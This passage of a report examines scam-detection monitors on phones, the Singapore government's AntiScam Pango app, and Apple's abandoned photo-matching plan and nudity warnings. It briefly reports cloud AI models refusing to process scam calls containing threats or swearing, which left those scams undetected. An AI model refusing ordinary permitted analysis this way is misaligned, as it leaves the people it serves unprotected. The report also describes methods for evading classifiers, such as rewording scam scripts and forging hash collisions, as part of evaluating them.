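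The scripted dialogues may have made the task too easy. A model that used only the length of each call ranked 86% of the pairs correctly when the researchers combined three training runs, although single runs varied widely. Length can't explain the ten-second scores, but this result shows that scripted scams can differ from other scripted calls in ways unrelated to fraud. A version retrained in Mandarin got only 71% right on a Mandarin benchmark with 7,021 test calls. Answering "fraud" every time would have scored 53%, and a much larger audio model had scored 84%.

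Vo and colleagues measured speed only on servers, where four processor threads took about five seconds to process a recording of roughly two minutes. The whole system has 95 million parameters, which is small even for a phone, so it could plausibly run on one. But they reported no figures for speed, memory use, heat or battery life on a phone.

### The price of warning early

Shen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment*, measured how much accuracy is lost when models decide before a call ends. Five large language models processed transcripts of Chinese calls and answered "fraud" or "safe" after each speaker's turn. They caught 98% to 100% of the scams. Most of the false alarms came from a set of artificial calls in which the harmless conversations contained suspicious words. On that set, four of the five models had a precision of only 70% to 77%. In earlier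 work, precision was 95% to 100% when the models had each complete call before answering.

In one false alarm, an airline agent was helping a customer change a flight, and the model flagged the call when the agent mentioned a payment. The rest of the conversation made clear that the payment was an ordinary rebooking fee.

The researchers then let the models answer "uncertain" and wait. Precision rose to between 77% and 85% for the same four models, but recall fell to between 90% and 98% across all five. In one scam, the flag moved from the sixth utterance, when the caller had mentioned card fraud and personal information, to the tenth, when he asked for ID card details. A warning at that point may still stop a bank transfer, but the victim may already be reading out the ID card number. The models are a few generations old, and newer ones probably make fewer of these mistakes, but they too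 can only use what the caller has already said.

### Harmless calls that resemble scams

False alarms look rare when the harmless conversations in a test are all everyday ones. *Detecting Voice Phishing with Precision* (Sim and Kim, 2025) showed this by testing Korean detectors on two sets of transcripts, each with 54 scams. The first set also had 216 ordinary conversations. The second had 58 harmless conversations that the researchers wrote to resemble scams, in which people told friends about scam calls, reported them to the police, discussed loans or received a genuine police summons.

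| Model | Accuracy with ordinary calls | Accuracy with lookalikes | Lookalikes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| **KoBERT, an older Korean model** | 98.5% | 56.3% | At least 45 of 58 |
| **Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), fine-tuned** | 100% | 94.6% | 6 of 58 |
| **GPT-4o, a large cloud model** | 100% | 99.1% | 1 of 58 |

The last column follows from the other two if both sets contain the same 54 scams, as the counts suggest. KoBERT made only four mistakes on the first set, so it missed at most four scams, and at least 45 of its 49 mistakes on the second set must be false alarms. Someone who judged it by the first set would have thought it ready for release, but in use it would often interrupt people warning a friend about a scam.

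Llama 3 did far better, but even at its best it flagged about one lookalike in ten. When the researchers divided the transcripts into longer or shorter blocks, its accuracy on the second set was between 87.5% and 91%.

Text conversations cause similar problems. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) describes a system that keeps a running summary of a chat and uses it to judge new messages. It wrongly flagged 4 of 150 ordinary chats (2.7%) and 5 of 76 harmless chats that resembled scams (6.6%). Innocent wrong-number messages were the hardest, with 2 false alarms in 10. The paper calls 6.6% a realistic upper bound for everyday use. That seems optimistic, because the researchers wrote the 76 chats themselves, and with so few the true rate could be as high as 14.5% even for chats of that kind.

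Part of the difficulty may be that the models don't follow conversations well. *Towards Safer Calls for Everyone* (Kang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested open language models on a Korean benchmark of four tasks. Models of every size did poorly at classifying a call's topic and recognising its dialogue structure. A model that can't keep track of who is asking whom for what could easily mistake a victim's account of a scam for the scam itself.

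Recordings of real scams have a different bias. Shen and colleagues took theirs from video sites, where people post calls that somebody has recognised as fraud, so the most convincing calls, whose targets never realised, are probably missing. Recordings also can't show how a warning would change what the user says next, or how the scammer would respond. In many of these datasets roughly half the calls are scams, so precision measured on them doesn't apply to everyday use, where scams are a much smaller share of calls.

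### Threatening calls and personal details

Some models fail on the most frightening calls. *Exploring the Limits of Audio-Based Detection of Turkish Phone Call Scams* tested seven cloud models on 100 calls from YouTube, half of them scams. Each model judged every call from the audio and again from a transcript. Out of 350 scam judgments in each format, the models missed 17 scams with the audio and 6 with an uncorrected transcript.

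Most of the difference came from content filters, which made models refuse to process calls that contained swearing, extortion or someone posing as the police. The researchers counted each refusal as a missed scam. The test is small, but the problem matters for design because a monitor that treats a refusal as "no scam" will give no warning when a caller is shouting threats. The developer could have the monitor check the transcript instead, or have it tell the user that it couldn't check the call.

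Using a cloud model also means sending it the conversation. Wang and colleagues built MASK, a tool that removes personal details on the phone before the conversation is sent. They compared four ways of doing this, using real Chinese calls and four cloud models.

| What the phone sends | Scams caught | Personal details removed |
|---|---|---|
| **The original transcript** | 94–96% | None |
| **The transcript, with placeholders such as "[NAME]"** | 92–100% | 100% |
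| **A short summary** | 72–78% | 90% |
| **Counts of selected keywords** | 32–98% | 100% |
| **Counts of names, numbers and other details** | 6–16% | 100% |

Using placeholders barely reduced accuracy, because the models could still use the storyline. Keyword counts were unreliable. One model caught 98% of scams this way, but only 49% of its flags were correct.

The 100% result for placeholders is less reassuring than it looks because the researchers used the same kind of software to find personal details and to check that none remained. The check would miss whatever the software had missed the first time. Even with every name removed, a transcript can describe an illness, a debt or an affair that someone who knows the family would recognise.

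A small model running on the phone would avoid sending anything off the device. But when Wang and colleagues tested small models without fine-tuning them for scams, the models classified only 62% to 79% of calls correctly.

### Disguised scams

Unlike most of these tests, *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (Salman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) included deliberate attempts to fool the detectors. The researchers sent spam from a new SIM card to three filtering apps, then altered the messages in ways that real text messaging would preserve. The most damaging alterations reduced the apps' accuracy from 79–90% to 40–43%. Even before the alterations, two of the apps flagged 4% and 6% of harmless messages. The researchers told the developers about their findings six months before publication but got no reply.

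These figures measure spam rather than fraud. The study counts advertising as spam, and promotions were the largest group of messages that the apps missed. Missing an advert does much less harm than missing a fake bank alert.

Retraining a model on altered messages helped it resist similar alterations but helped much less with different ones. Salman and colleagues got better results by combining several models of different designs and flagging a message even if only a minority of them classified it as spam. This caught more disguised spam but raised more false alarms, so they recommend more cautious settings for messages from banks and for security codes. *Scam Shield* (2025) describes a similar combination of voting and retraining, which used automatic changes to the text to expand 5,000 collected messages to 20,000. Such changes are a fairly mild test because they don't adapt to the detector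 the way a determined scammer would.

Call monitors are vulnerable to rewording too. In *Talking Like a Phisher*, Li, Manickam and colleagues (2025) used language models to reword Korean scam scripts, which cut the accuracy of older classifiers based on word frequency by up to 31 percentage points. They used software to check that the meaning stayed similar, but this can't show whether the new scripts would still persuade a victim, as they must to be useful to a scammer.

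Defenders should still expect scammers to practise against the monitor. Anyone can buy a phone that has one, and a published copy of the model would let scammers practise faster, which is one drawback of opening a model to outside inspection.

### New stories, languages and apps

A monitor can also lose accuracy when scammers make no attempt to disguise their calls. A call becomes a training example only after someone recognises it as a scam and releases the recording or transcript, so training data lags behind current scams. Sim and Kim had 219 transcripts of real phishing calls and wrote another 35 themselves, partly to cover tactics that agencies had reported between 2020 and 2023. The newest of those tactics were more than a year old when the study appeared. Frequent updates shorten this delay, but each one can change which harmless calls the monitor flags.

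Language seems to be a smaller obstacle for large models than for small ones. The cloud models missed very few Turkish scams when they had transcripts, although Turkish has far less training data than English. This is little evidence of how well a phone-sized model fine-tuned on English calls would detect scams in other languages. Such a model may also understand the words of a foreign scam without knowing local practices, such as which office really phones people about unpaid bills.

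Adnan and colleagues tested their system on 83 romance scams with a median length of 469 messages. It flagged all of them, after nine messages on average, whereas a model that used only the last six messages caught 48%. The set contained no harmless courtships, so a system that flagged every new romance would also have scored 100%. The comparison still shows that a monitor can miss many long scams if it keeps no record of earlier messages.

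Monitors also lose context when a scammer moves the conversation to another app. The monitor in the first app has only the friendly opening, and any monitor in the second starts without it. Adnan and colleagues' system treats a request to move elsewhere as a warning sign, which helps if it comes early enough. But people also move from a dating app to a messaging app for innocent reasons, so the request alone is weak evidence of a scam. A monitor built into the phone's operating system could follow the conversation from app to app, but it would have to analyse far more of the owner's private life.

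### What people do with a warning

*It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment* did not include a user study, and Shen and colleagues left users' reactions for later research. Kim and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on Korean scam calls, played a call from a fake prosecutor to 98 participants. The participants knew that the caller might be genuine or a scammer, and they rated their suspicion at five stages. One group got no warning, another got a single warning when the caller asked about money, and the third got help at every stage, including predictions of what the caller would say next.

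| Stage of the call | No warning | One warning | Help at every stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. The caller describes a case** | 5.07 | 5.40 | 5.63 |
| **3. The caller sets up a recorded interview** | 4.13 | 3.87 | 4.63 |
| **4. The caller asks about money** | 5.23 | 6.00 | 6.27 |
| **5. The caller announces a summons** | 4.43 | 5.63 | 5.73 |

Kim and colleagues found no significant difference between one warning and none, and concluded that a single alert has only a temporary effect. The averages don't fit that conclusion well, because at the last stage the two groups that had received warnings were almost level, and both were more than a point above the group that hadn't. If the researchers compared averages over the whole call, they included three stages that came before the single warning. The third group received predictions as well as more warnings, so the experiment can't show which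 made the difference.

The clearer finding is that suspicion fell in all three groups during the first three stages, while the caller was building up the story, and rose only when he asked about money. People may therefore most need a warning before the caller asks about money, when the conversation contains the least evidence of a scam. The experiment measured suspicion, though, and a suspicious person may still stay on the line. Kim and colleagues point out that scammers can use legal threats or forged documents to talk a victim out of believing a warning.

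*Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (2025) compared people who judged messaging scams with AI help to a control group without it. The help made people more accurate, most of all on scams that are hard to spot, such as fake job adverts. Young participants improved even though they rated the help less useful than others did. Satisfaction surveys, such as the survey of beta testers that Google cites, are therefore a poor guide to whether a monitor protects people.

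Adnan and colleagues looked more closely at what people do when they reject a warning. Their 45 participants judged conversations shown with the system's verdicts, which included 270 scam warnings. They chose a safe action after 87% of the warnings. They rejected 33 warnings outright but still chose a safe action in two-thirds of those cases, and continued the conversation in seven. In another 13 cases, they agreed with the warning but continued anyway. Clearer evidence of fraud wouldn't have helped those people much, since they already believed the conversation was a scam. They may have needed a simple next step, such as a button that ends the conversation or calls their bank.

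The study had no control group, so the 87% doesn't show that the warnings worked. In a separate survey by the same researchers, 83% of 100 people without the system chose the safe answer when asked how to respond to a pressured or secretive request. The two questions differed, but the similar results suggest that many participants would have acted safely without a warning. The participants were also making choices in a test, with no money at stake and no scammer pressing them for an answer.

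A missed scam may do more harm if the user trusts the monitor. In a study by Adnan and colleagues, participants at least partly accepted 85% of the system's "not scam" verdicts, almost the same share as for its warnings. Phone monitors usually stay silent instead of giving such a verdict, and they are also silent during calls they never checked. After months without a warning, a user may take that silence as a sign that the caller is honest.

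These experiments didn't measure whether people are more likely to trust a scam when a monitor misses it and gives no warning. Researchers could test this by playing the same undetected scam to people who believe a monitor is running and to people who know they have none, then comparing how many comply. They could also test whether a status message helps. "This call is not being checked" would correct people who assume that it is, but "Checking this call" might make people trust the call even more if no warning follows.

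## AntiScam Pango, a message monitor built by Singapore's government

AntiScam Pango is an Android app that warns people about likely scams in SMS, WhatsApp and Telegram messages. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, built it with the AI laboratory Google DeepMind and presented a public beta on 4 November 2026. It analyses conversations on the user's phone, as the monitors from Google and the Korean carriers do, but it differs from them because a government built it and it reads messages from other companies' apps without their cooperation.

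### How it judges a conversation

DeepMind had announced the project three weeks earlier. Geewax and de Andrés (2026), in *On-Device AI Against Scams*, described using small models from Gemma, Google's family of openly published models, to detect scams in private chats without sending data to the cloud. Punto Informatico's *Google crea AI anti-truffa che analizza i messaggi sullo smartphone* summarises the design:

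1. A small program checks incoming messages for suspicious signs, which uses little power.
2. If it finds any, a specialised Gemma model analyses a larger set of messages for signs of manipulation, such as impersonation or unusual requests.
3. If the model also suspects a scam, the phone shows a warning.

According to Lianhe Zaobao's *用AI分析手机聊天示警诈骗 政府科技局推新应用Pango* (2026), the app links successive messages from the same sender and explains in its warning what looks suspicious. It doesn't block or delete anything. The user can check the explanation, for example by ringing her bank if the app warns that the sender is posing as the bank.

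Linking messages helps with slow scams. A fake recruiter may chat for days before asking for a fee to complete the paperwork, and none of the early messages would look wrong on its own. But Gemma only analyses messages after the small program has found something, so a scam that the small program misses never reaches the better model.

GovTech and Google trained the model on anonymised scam reports and information about local scams, not on citizens' private chats. Siew (2026), in *Google partners Singapore government for latest AI tools to fight scams*, reports that this training should help the model spot people impersonating Singapore's banks, public institutions and well-known figures, and that it will continue as scams change. The model mainly recognises scams in English, according to Radar Digital's *AntiScam Pango* (2026). Singapore's other official languages are Malay, Mandarin and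 Tamil, and older people who speak little English may get the least protection. GovTech also recommends a phone with at least 8 gigabytes of memory, which many cheap models lack.

### Reading encrypted chats through notifications

Pango reads encrypted messages from notifications, after the recipient's phone has decrypted them. When a message arrives, WhatsApp gives Android the sender's name and a preview to display. Android also passes this notification to any app with the Notification Listener permission, which smartwatch apps use to show messages. WhatsApp doesn't have to agree to this, and its encryption still works as designed. Pango isn't available on the iPhone, which has no similar way for apps to read notification text.

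The permission limits what Pango can read. According to Pango's help page on permissions, the app can't open a messaging app, scroll through old chats or see anything from before it was installed. Pango's *Are there messages the app might miss?* adds that the app may miss messages in muted chats and those that arrive while the user is reading the conversation.

The last gap is serious because a victim exchanging messages with a scammer usually has the chat open. Pango may scan a friendly greeting that arrives while the phone is in a pocket, then miss the request for money ten minutes later. It also reads mostly one side of the conversation, since people's own replies don't normally produce notifications. Photos and voice messages give it little text to analyze. The help page warns users that the absence of an alert doesn't guarantee safety.

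Within these limits, Pango covers more conversations than Google's message monitor because it also checks messages from saved contacts. GovTech includes them because a scammer may have taken over a friend's account. As a result, a daughter's genuine request for money can set off a warning. Users can let the app read their contact list to reduce unnecessary alerts, but it still flags suspicious messages from people on the list.

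Android normally gives a notification listener the notifications from every app, so Pango's code has to ignore all but those from the three apps it covers. Users can switch off scanning for any of the three, and according to Pango's *Can I choose which apps are scanned?*, it doesn't read notifications from apps that are switched off. GovTech plans to cover more messaging apps. It could add them in an update without a new Android permission, so GovTech will decide whether to ask users first.

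A less careful app with the same access to notifications could copy private messages and bank alerts to a server. It could also dismiss a bank's fraud warning before the user saw it, or reply to a message through its notification. Newer versions of Android hide one-time passwords from most apps with this access, but not the rest of a person's messages. Siew reports that Google's fraud protection has blocked more than 3.3 million attempts to install potentially malicious apps on over 770,000 devices in Singapore. If Pango gets people used to giving a government app access to their notifications, scammers have a reason to build a fake one.

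### What 89% could mean

PostToday (2026), a Thai news site, gives Pango's accuracy as 89% but doesn't define the figure, describe the test data or give a false positive rate. It also says the model had been available in Singapore since 14 October, but that was the date of the announcement, not of the beta. Punto Informatico's summary of DeepMind's post noted that Google had not yet given detailed figures on effectiveness or false alarms.

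The possible meanings differ greatly. The table applies them to an invented test with 100 scam conversations and 100 harmless ones.

| Meaning of 89% | Scams caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy, if every mistake is a missed scam** | 78 | 0 |
| **Accuracy, if every mistake is a false alarm** | 100 | 22 |
| **Recall** | 89 | Unknown |
| **Precision** | Unknown | 11 of every 100 flags |

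At the false positive rate in the second row, a person who hears from 50 honest senders a week would get about 11 false warnings. That would make the app unbearable, so the real rate is probably much lower, but the published figure doesn't rule out a rate this high.

As with Google's call monitor, testing the model alone would overstate how many scams the whole app catches. If Gemma catches 89% of the scams it analyses, but the small program passes on only 90% of all scams, the app catches about 80%. That figure excludes messages that never produced a notification.

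A better disclosure would take little effort. For *Scam Sentinel*, a Gemma model fine-tuned for a 2026 hackathon, Alice0914 reported accuracy, precision, recall, F1 and the false positive rate on the same 300 samples. GovTech itself warned that false positives "erode trust in the system and its partners" in *How Jian Ming is tackling scams at their roots*, a profile of an employee who works against scams.

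### A second copy of private messages

Pango stores scanned messages on the phone so that the user can review them. Pango's *How long are scanned messages saved on my phone?* lists storage periods of 7, 14 or 28 days, with 14 recommended. The app automatically deletes messages when the chosen period ends. Deleting the app deletes its history immediately.

Anyone who can unlock the phone and open Pango, including a controlling partner or a parent, may be able to read this history. Deleting a chat in WhatsApp wouldn't necessarily delete Pango's copy. If a sender sets WhatsApp messages to disappear after 24 hours but Pango has stored the text from the notification, the recommended setting could keep it for another 13 days, and the sender would have no way of knowing.

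Pango needs some memory of a conversation to connect a request for money with last week's flattery. The history also helps users dispute false alarms, which is almost impossible with Google's call monitor. But the app could keep a readable history only for flagged conversations and require a PIN or fingerprint to view it. GovTech says it holds no backup of these records, but an auditor should also check whether Android's backup service copies them to the user's Google account.

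### Three accounts of what leaves the phone

Users can report a message they think is a scam. Pango's *What exactly gets sent when I report a message?* says the report contains the text and the sender's number or handle. The app masks any national identity number in the message and shows the user the report before sending it. If the authorities confirm the scam, they can add the sender to official blocklists. Users can't withdraw a report, and the page doesn't mention a way for the sender to contest one, which matters if a user believes a false alarm and reports an honest stranger.

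GovTech's help pages disagree about whether anything besides a submitted report leaves the phone. Pango's *Can anyone else see my private messages?* says nothing else does. Pango's *Does anything ever leave my phone?* says that optional analytics, which are off by default, also send aggregated information about scam patterns, without message contents. Radar Digital mentions a third category, technical data that the app needs to operate.

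The most likely explanation is that someone oversimplified one page. But an auditor who records the phone's traffic, as in the tests described for ixi-O, needs to know which uploads would break the promise.

| What may leave the phone | Expected uploads with analytics off | Expected uploads with analytics on |
|---|---|---|
| **Reports only** | None | None |
| **Reports and analytics** | None | Summaries of scam patterns |
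| **Reports, analytics and technical data** | Technical data | Technical data and summaries |

The table assumes that the user submits no reports during the test. A small encrypted upload with analytics off would then break the first two promises but could be allowed under the third. The auditor couldn't tell from its size whether it contained a crash log or a flag. GovTech could prevent this confusion by publishing one list of everything the app sends, including the exact fields, and updating it with every version.

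A phone can only add up its own owner's messages, so "aggregated" data from a phone covers one person, although the word usually suggests a total for many people. A record that one phone received three job scams and a romance scam this week contains no message text, but it still reveals something about the phone's owner if the server can tell which phone sent it.

### A government as the author

The government has a strong case for building Pango. PostToday reports that scams account for more than half of crimes in Singapore and have cost victims over S$4 billion since 2019. A government has a duty to reduce such losses, and unlike an advertising company, it has no commercial reason to study people's chats. Jasmin Lau, the minister who announced the beta, said end-to-end encryption protects privacy but also makes it hard for outsiders to notice a suspicious conversation and warn the victim.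 Warning users on their phones is a reasonable answer, and much less intrusive than weakening the encryption.

But the same government can investigate, arrest and prosecute the people whose messages its app reads. Pango's *Can the government read my messages?* answers "No", because the AI runs on the phone and the app transmits a message only if the user reports it. That answer describes the current design, which GovTech can change through an update. It also doesn't cover Singapore's police, who can search phones when they investigate serious offences and might find messages in Pango's history that the owner had deleted elsewhere.

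Singapore has experienced this kind of function creep before. TraceTogether, the government's COVID-19 contact-tracing app, also kept its records on people's phones for a limited time, and ministers said the authorities would use the data only for contact tracing. In January 2021 the government acknowledged that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. After public criticism, Parliament restricted that use to serious crimes. The episode shows that a promise to limit how data is used is weak if a general police power can override it, though it isn't evidence that anyone plans to misuse Pango.

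The police also have a legitimate use for early warnings. Singapore Police Force's *Joint Operation Between The Anti-Scam Centre And Four Partners Led To Disruption* (2026) describes how officers and four banks exchanged information to identify likely victims, and disrupted more than 900 scam attempts. With a flag from Pango, police could learn about a victim before any money moved. GovTech rules out sending flags automatically in its help pages, but a future minister could make a sympathetic case for doing so. KT's customers in South Korea already share flags with a bank.

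The government also requires seven messaging and conferencing services, including WhatsApp and Telegram, to make it harder for strangers to contact users and to prevent fake accounts from impersonating officials, according to AsiaOne's *Combatting scams* (2026). Neither requirement concerns the content of private messages. But if Pango worked well, the government could cite it as proof that apps can check encrypted conversations, and require the apps to do it themselves.

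Independent oversight is harder when the developer is a public agency. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act binds companies but exempts public agencies, which follow separate government rules on data. A law would protect users better than a help page if it barred the police from using Pango's records except to investigate a scam the user has reported.

### What outsiders can check

Researchers can study the Gemma model that GovTech started from, because Google publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Those weights don't show what GovTech's fine-tuning changed. For that, researchers need the fine-tuned weights, the first program, and the rules for combining that program with the model. Coverage of the launch by PostToday and Radar Digital mentions no public release of these or of the app's code, and Radar Digital reported that Pango's effectiveness in wide use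 had not been independently verified.

Outsiders can run scripted tests without the developer's help, and these tests are easier with Pango than with a call monitor because a researcher only has to send messages to a phone with the chats closed. Including messages about protests or trade unions would show whether the app warns about anything besides fraud. The tests wouldn't detect messages that the app secretly flagged without showing a warning, so the researcher would also need the code.

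GovTech intends to keep training the model, so researchers would have to repeat the test. With a public log of model versions, they would at least know when to repeat it.

### Joining Pango to ScamShield

GovTech calls Pango experimental and tells most people to use ScamShield, the government's established app. Mothership (2020) reported that the National Crime Prevention Council, a GovTech team and the police launched ScamShield together. ScamShield blocks calls and filters SMS messages from numbers people have already reported, whereas Pango can flag a sender nobody has reported yet. GovTech will explore adding Pango's capabilities to ScamShield, according to *GovTech's new AntiScam Pango app analyses notifications to flag suspicious conversations* (Wong, 2026).

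A merger would bring message monitoring to people who installed ScamShield for other reasons. Android would still require them to grant notification access, so GovTech couldn't start reading their chats without asking. But people may approve the request with little thought if they have trusted the app for years. The merged app would also combine a model that classifies private conversations with a system that blocks senders. If GovTech let the model's flags trigger blocking, a false positive could make a legitimate message disappear instead of just adding a warning to it.

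ScamShield also has closer links to other government systems. Open Government Products, the GovTech team that runs it, says on its *ScamShield* page that the authorities verify the scams users report, and that the team has begun sharing data from these reports with another GovTech anti-scam system. According to GovTech's *Scam prevention*, the agency and the police also send scam signals, such as the addresses of fraudulent websites, to an international exchange. Pango's private history should stay separate from this data sharing, and an auditor would have to check again after the merger that it does.

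A merger could improve oversight in one respect, because ScamShield's team publishes its failures. Open Government Products reported on an experiment with weekly alerts about scam trends. Of the survey respondents who had read an alert, 97% found it useful. But only 13.3% of eligible users had opted in, and about 16% of those opened a typical alert, so roughly two in 100 eligible users read it. The team couldn't establish that the alerts changed anyone's behaviour, and removed them. A similar report on Pango would include how many warnings users judged to be wrong, and how many people lost money after the app gave no warning.

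## Apple's plan to scan for child abuse images, and its nudity warnings

Pango warns only its user, unless she reports a message. In August 2021 Apple announced two systems. One worked in much the same way as Pango, warning children about nudity in Messages, the iPhone's texting app. The other compared photos on their way to iCloud Photos, Apple's online photo storage, with a database of known child abuse images, and could lead to a report to the police. Apple released the nudity warnings and has kept extending them, but it abandoned the photo matching before launch.

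| 2021 design | Photo matching | Nudity warnings |
|---|---|---|
| **Target** | Copies of known abuse images | Nudity in any picture, old or new |
| **Who learned of a flag** | Apple, after about 30 matches, then possibly the authorities | The child, and in some cases a parent |
| **Did the phone's user see it?** | No | Yes |
| **How to avoid it** | Turn off iCloud Photos | Parents had to turn it on |

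### How the matching was meant to work

The matching relied on a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint of a picture that stays the same if somebody crops it, resizes it or turns it black and white. Apple's version, NeuralHash, was 96 bits long, according to *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022). It recognised copies of particular pictures but could not identify abuse in other pictures, so it would have missed every new abuse image and could have matched a parent's photo of a child in the bath only by accident.

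Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) summarised the system, and Apple (2021) described its safeguards in a longer security review:

1. **List:** Child-safety organisations supply hashes of images they have verified. Apple keeps only those that at least two organisations, under different governments, have supplied independently.
2. **Blinding:** Apple scrambles each hash with a secret key that only it knows, as Educated Guesswork explains, and builds the scrambled list into the phone's operating system. Nobody can read the original hashes from the phone.
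3. **Matching:** Before a photo goes to iCloud, the phone computes its hash and compares it with the list. A cryptographic technique called private set intersection keeps the result hidden from the phone itself.
4. **Voucher:** The phone encrypts the result, the hash and a low-resolution copy of the photo into a "safety voucher", and uploads it with the photo.
5. **Threshold:** Each voucher contains one share of a key, which Apple's server can reach only if the photo matches. The server needs about 30 shares to rebuild the key and open the matching vouchers. The phone also sends some dummy vouchers, so that Apple can't count an account's matches before then.
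6. **Review:** The server checks the low-resolution copies with a second, independent hash, and then an Apple employee looks at them. If they show abuse, Apple closes the account and reports it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse that works with the police.

This design kept Apple from learning about most people's photos, but it also hid users' flags from them. Someone Apple had wrongly flagged would have found out only when Apple closed their account, and could then have appealed.

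### One in a trillion

Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year. It had run NeuralHash on 100 million harmless photos and found three false matches, and on about 500,000 pictures of adult pornography and found none. To be cautious, it assumed the real error rate was one in a million, about 33 times the rate it had measured. It also assumed everyone's photo library was larger than the largest real one. It used these figures to choose a threshold of 30 matches.

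The arithmetic is correct. At one error per million photos, a library of five million would contain five false matches on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of reaching 30 false matches is still below one in a trillion. Apple's system would have wrongly flagged someone only after many separate mistakes about that person, whereas a call monitor that warns after a single suspicious fragment can raise a false alarm after one.

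The weak assumption is that false matches occur independently. A library of similar pictures might produce several at once, and an attacker can cause them deliberately. The figure also doesn't account for missed cases. A person with 20 known abuse images would have stayed below the threshold, so Apple would not have found out about them.

### Accidental and constructed matches

An early version of NeuralHash was already in iOS 14.3. According to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021), a developer named Asuhariet Yvgar extracted the algorithm and rebuilt it, and another user then made two different images with the same hash. Apple replied that it would use a different version to detect abuse images.

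Abelson and colleagues report that within 48 hours of the code's publication, people had altered pictures to match the hash of an image they had chosen. Somebody also released a toolkit for doing this. Matches also occurred by accident, and the paper shows two pairs from ImageNet, a public collection of 14 million images. Those images form about 100 trillion possible pairs, so the accidental matches are consistent with Apple's claim that such matches are rare. The deliberate matches are more serious because an error rate measured on ordinary photos can't predict how often an attacker will succeed.

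Framing an innocent person would still have been difficult. An attacker would have needed the hash of an image on the blinded list, and would have had to get about 30 altered pictures into the victim's library. Those pictures would then have had to fool a second hash that Apple kept secret, and a human reviewer. The second hash was a weaker barrier than it sounds because, as Abelson and colleagues note, a change that confuses one perceptual hash often confuses others.

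Evasion was easier, and in one cited experiment researchers hid 99.9% of images from detection with changes that people could barely see. Looser matching would catch more altered copies but would flag too many harmless photos to review. The system would therefore have worked best against people who did not try to evade it.

### Why Apple dropped the plan

Apple postponed the launch in September 2021, after the attacks on NeuralHash, and had scrapped the plan by 2023, according to the blog post *A (late) Layman’s Overview of the Technology Behind Apple’s CSAM Detection*. In August 2023 Apple explained its decision to the Heat Initiative, a campaign group that wanted it to detect abuse images in iCloud. Apple argued that scanning everyone's stored photos would create new ways for thieves to steal data, and that searching for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance.

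In 2021 Apple responded to the worry about surveillance by promising to refuse any request to add other images to the list, but by 2023 it was raising the same worry itself. The attacks on NeuralHash help explain the delay, but Apple's later reasons would count against the plan even if nobody could fool the hash.

### The notice to parents

The nudity warnings use a classifier that runs on the phone and checks each picture. In the 2021 design, the phone blurred a flagged picture and warned the child twice before showing or sending it. If the child was under 13, parents could also choose to be notified whenever the child went ahead after both warnings. The child knew in advance that the parents would be notified, and the notice didn't include the picture. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children Frequently Asked Questions* stated that the feature shared nothing with Apple, NCMEC or the police.

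Critics objected that some parents are dangerous. New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple's Concerning Privacy Changes* warned that the notices could expose young people to abuse by revealing their sexuality to their families. Abelson and colleagues pointed out that most threats to children come from people they know, including relatives. Even a correct flag can cause this harm, for example by revealing to a violent father something his daughter had good reason to hide.

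Apple removed the notice before it released the feature with iOS 15.2 in December 2021. The child could instead choose to message a trusted adult.

Apple had also considered that a controlling partner might force an adult to use an account set up as a child's. It argued that the victim would see both warnings, and that nobody would be notified if she declined to open the picture. The warnings prevent her partner from being notified without her knowledge, but he still has control over her because she can't look at an intimate picture without him being told.

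A false positive would also have given parents a reason to look through their child's messages. Apple noted that the picture stayed on the child's phone, so parents could check that it was harmless, but they would have had to go through the messages to do so.

A warning that only the user sees can still harm someone else. *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (Levy and Robinson, 2022) describes a monitor that mistakes an innocent conversation between two young people for grooming (an adult befriending a child in order to abuse them). The phone warns one young person and so implicitly accuses the other, who may lose a friend without knowing why. A scam monitor can do the same to a new acquaintance who asks for a loan.

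Parents have regained a role since iOS 18. If the family has set a passcode, a parent must enter it before a child under 13 can view a flagged picture. The phone doesn't notify the parent, so a child who leaves the picture blurred keeps it private. But if the classifier blurs a harmless holiday photo, the child must ask a parent to look at it. iOS 27 eases this a little by letting the parent uncover just part of the picture before deciding whether to allow it.

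### From one app to much of the phone

The feature, which Apple calls Communication Safety, now covers far more than Messages. The table follows Apple's current support page and its announcements.

| Software | What changed |
|---|---|
| **iOS 15.2** | Covers pictures in Messages, if parents turn it on |
| **iOS 17** | Adds video, file sharing between nearby devices, contact pictures, and some other companies' apps |
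| **iOS 18** | Requires a parent's passcode for children under 13 |
| **iOS 26** | Adds live FaceTime video calls and shared photo albums |
| **iOS 27** | Adds gore and violence |

In June 2025, Apple (2025) announced the extension to live calls. In September, Apple (2025) announced wider default protections for teenagers aged 13 to 17. 9to5Mac reported that these included Communication Safety and that the earlier defaults had covered only children under 13. Apple (2026) announced detection of gore and violence, and Apple also offers other developers tools to detect such content in their own apps.

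Adults can turn on a similar feature called Sensitive Content Warning. If it detects nudity in a FaceTime call, it pauses the sound and picture and lets the user resume or hang up, according to MacRumors. It warns only once per call. This makes false alarms less annoying, for example when a grandmother is watching a baby's bath, but a user who resumes gets no further warning.

Several of Apple's assurances from 2021 no longer describe the product. Apple stated in its security review that the feature was off by default and never generated reports for Apple or the police. It is now on by default for everyone under 18. A child who receives nudity in an iMessage or a FaceTime call can also report the sender to Apple, which receives the content and may forward it to the police. Apple announced these changes, and there is a good case for each of them. A child who receives an unwanted sexual picture,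 for example, should have an easy way to report it. But in five years, a monitor that parents had to turn on, for one kind of content in one app, has become a default across much of the phone.

Apple's 2021 documents give detailed error rates for NeuralHash, the monitor it abandoned, but none for the nudity classifier, and its support page gives none either. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pictures, a teenager who received 200 harmless pictures a week would see about two of them blurred. Like Google, Apple could publish laboratory results without using anyone's private pictures.

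### The case against scanning on the device

Apple's photo matching was the main example in Abelson and colleagues' case against client-side scanning. Their argument has six main premises:

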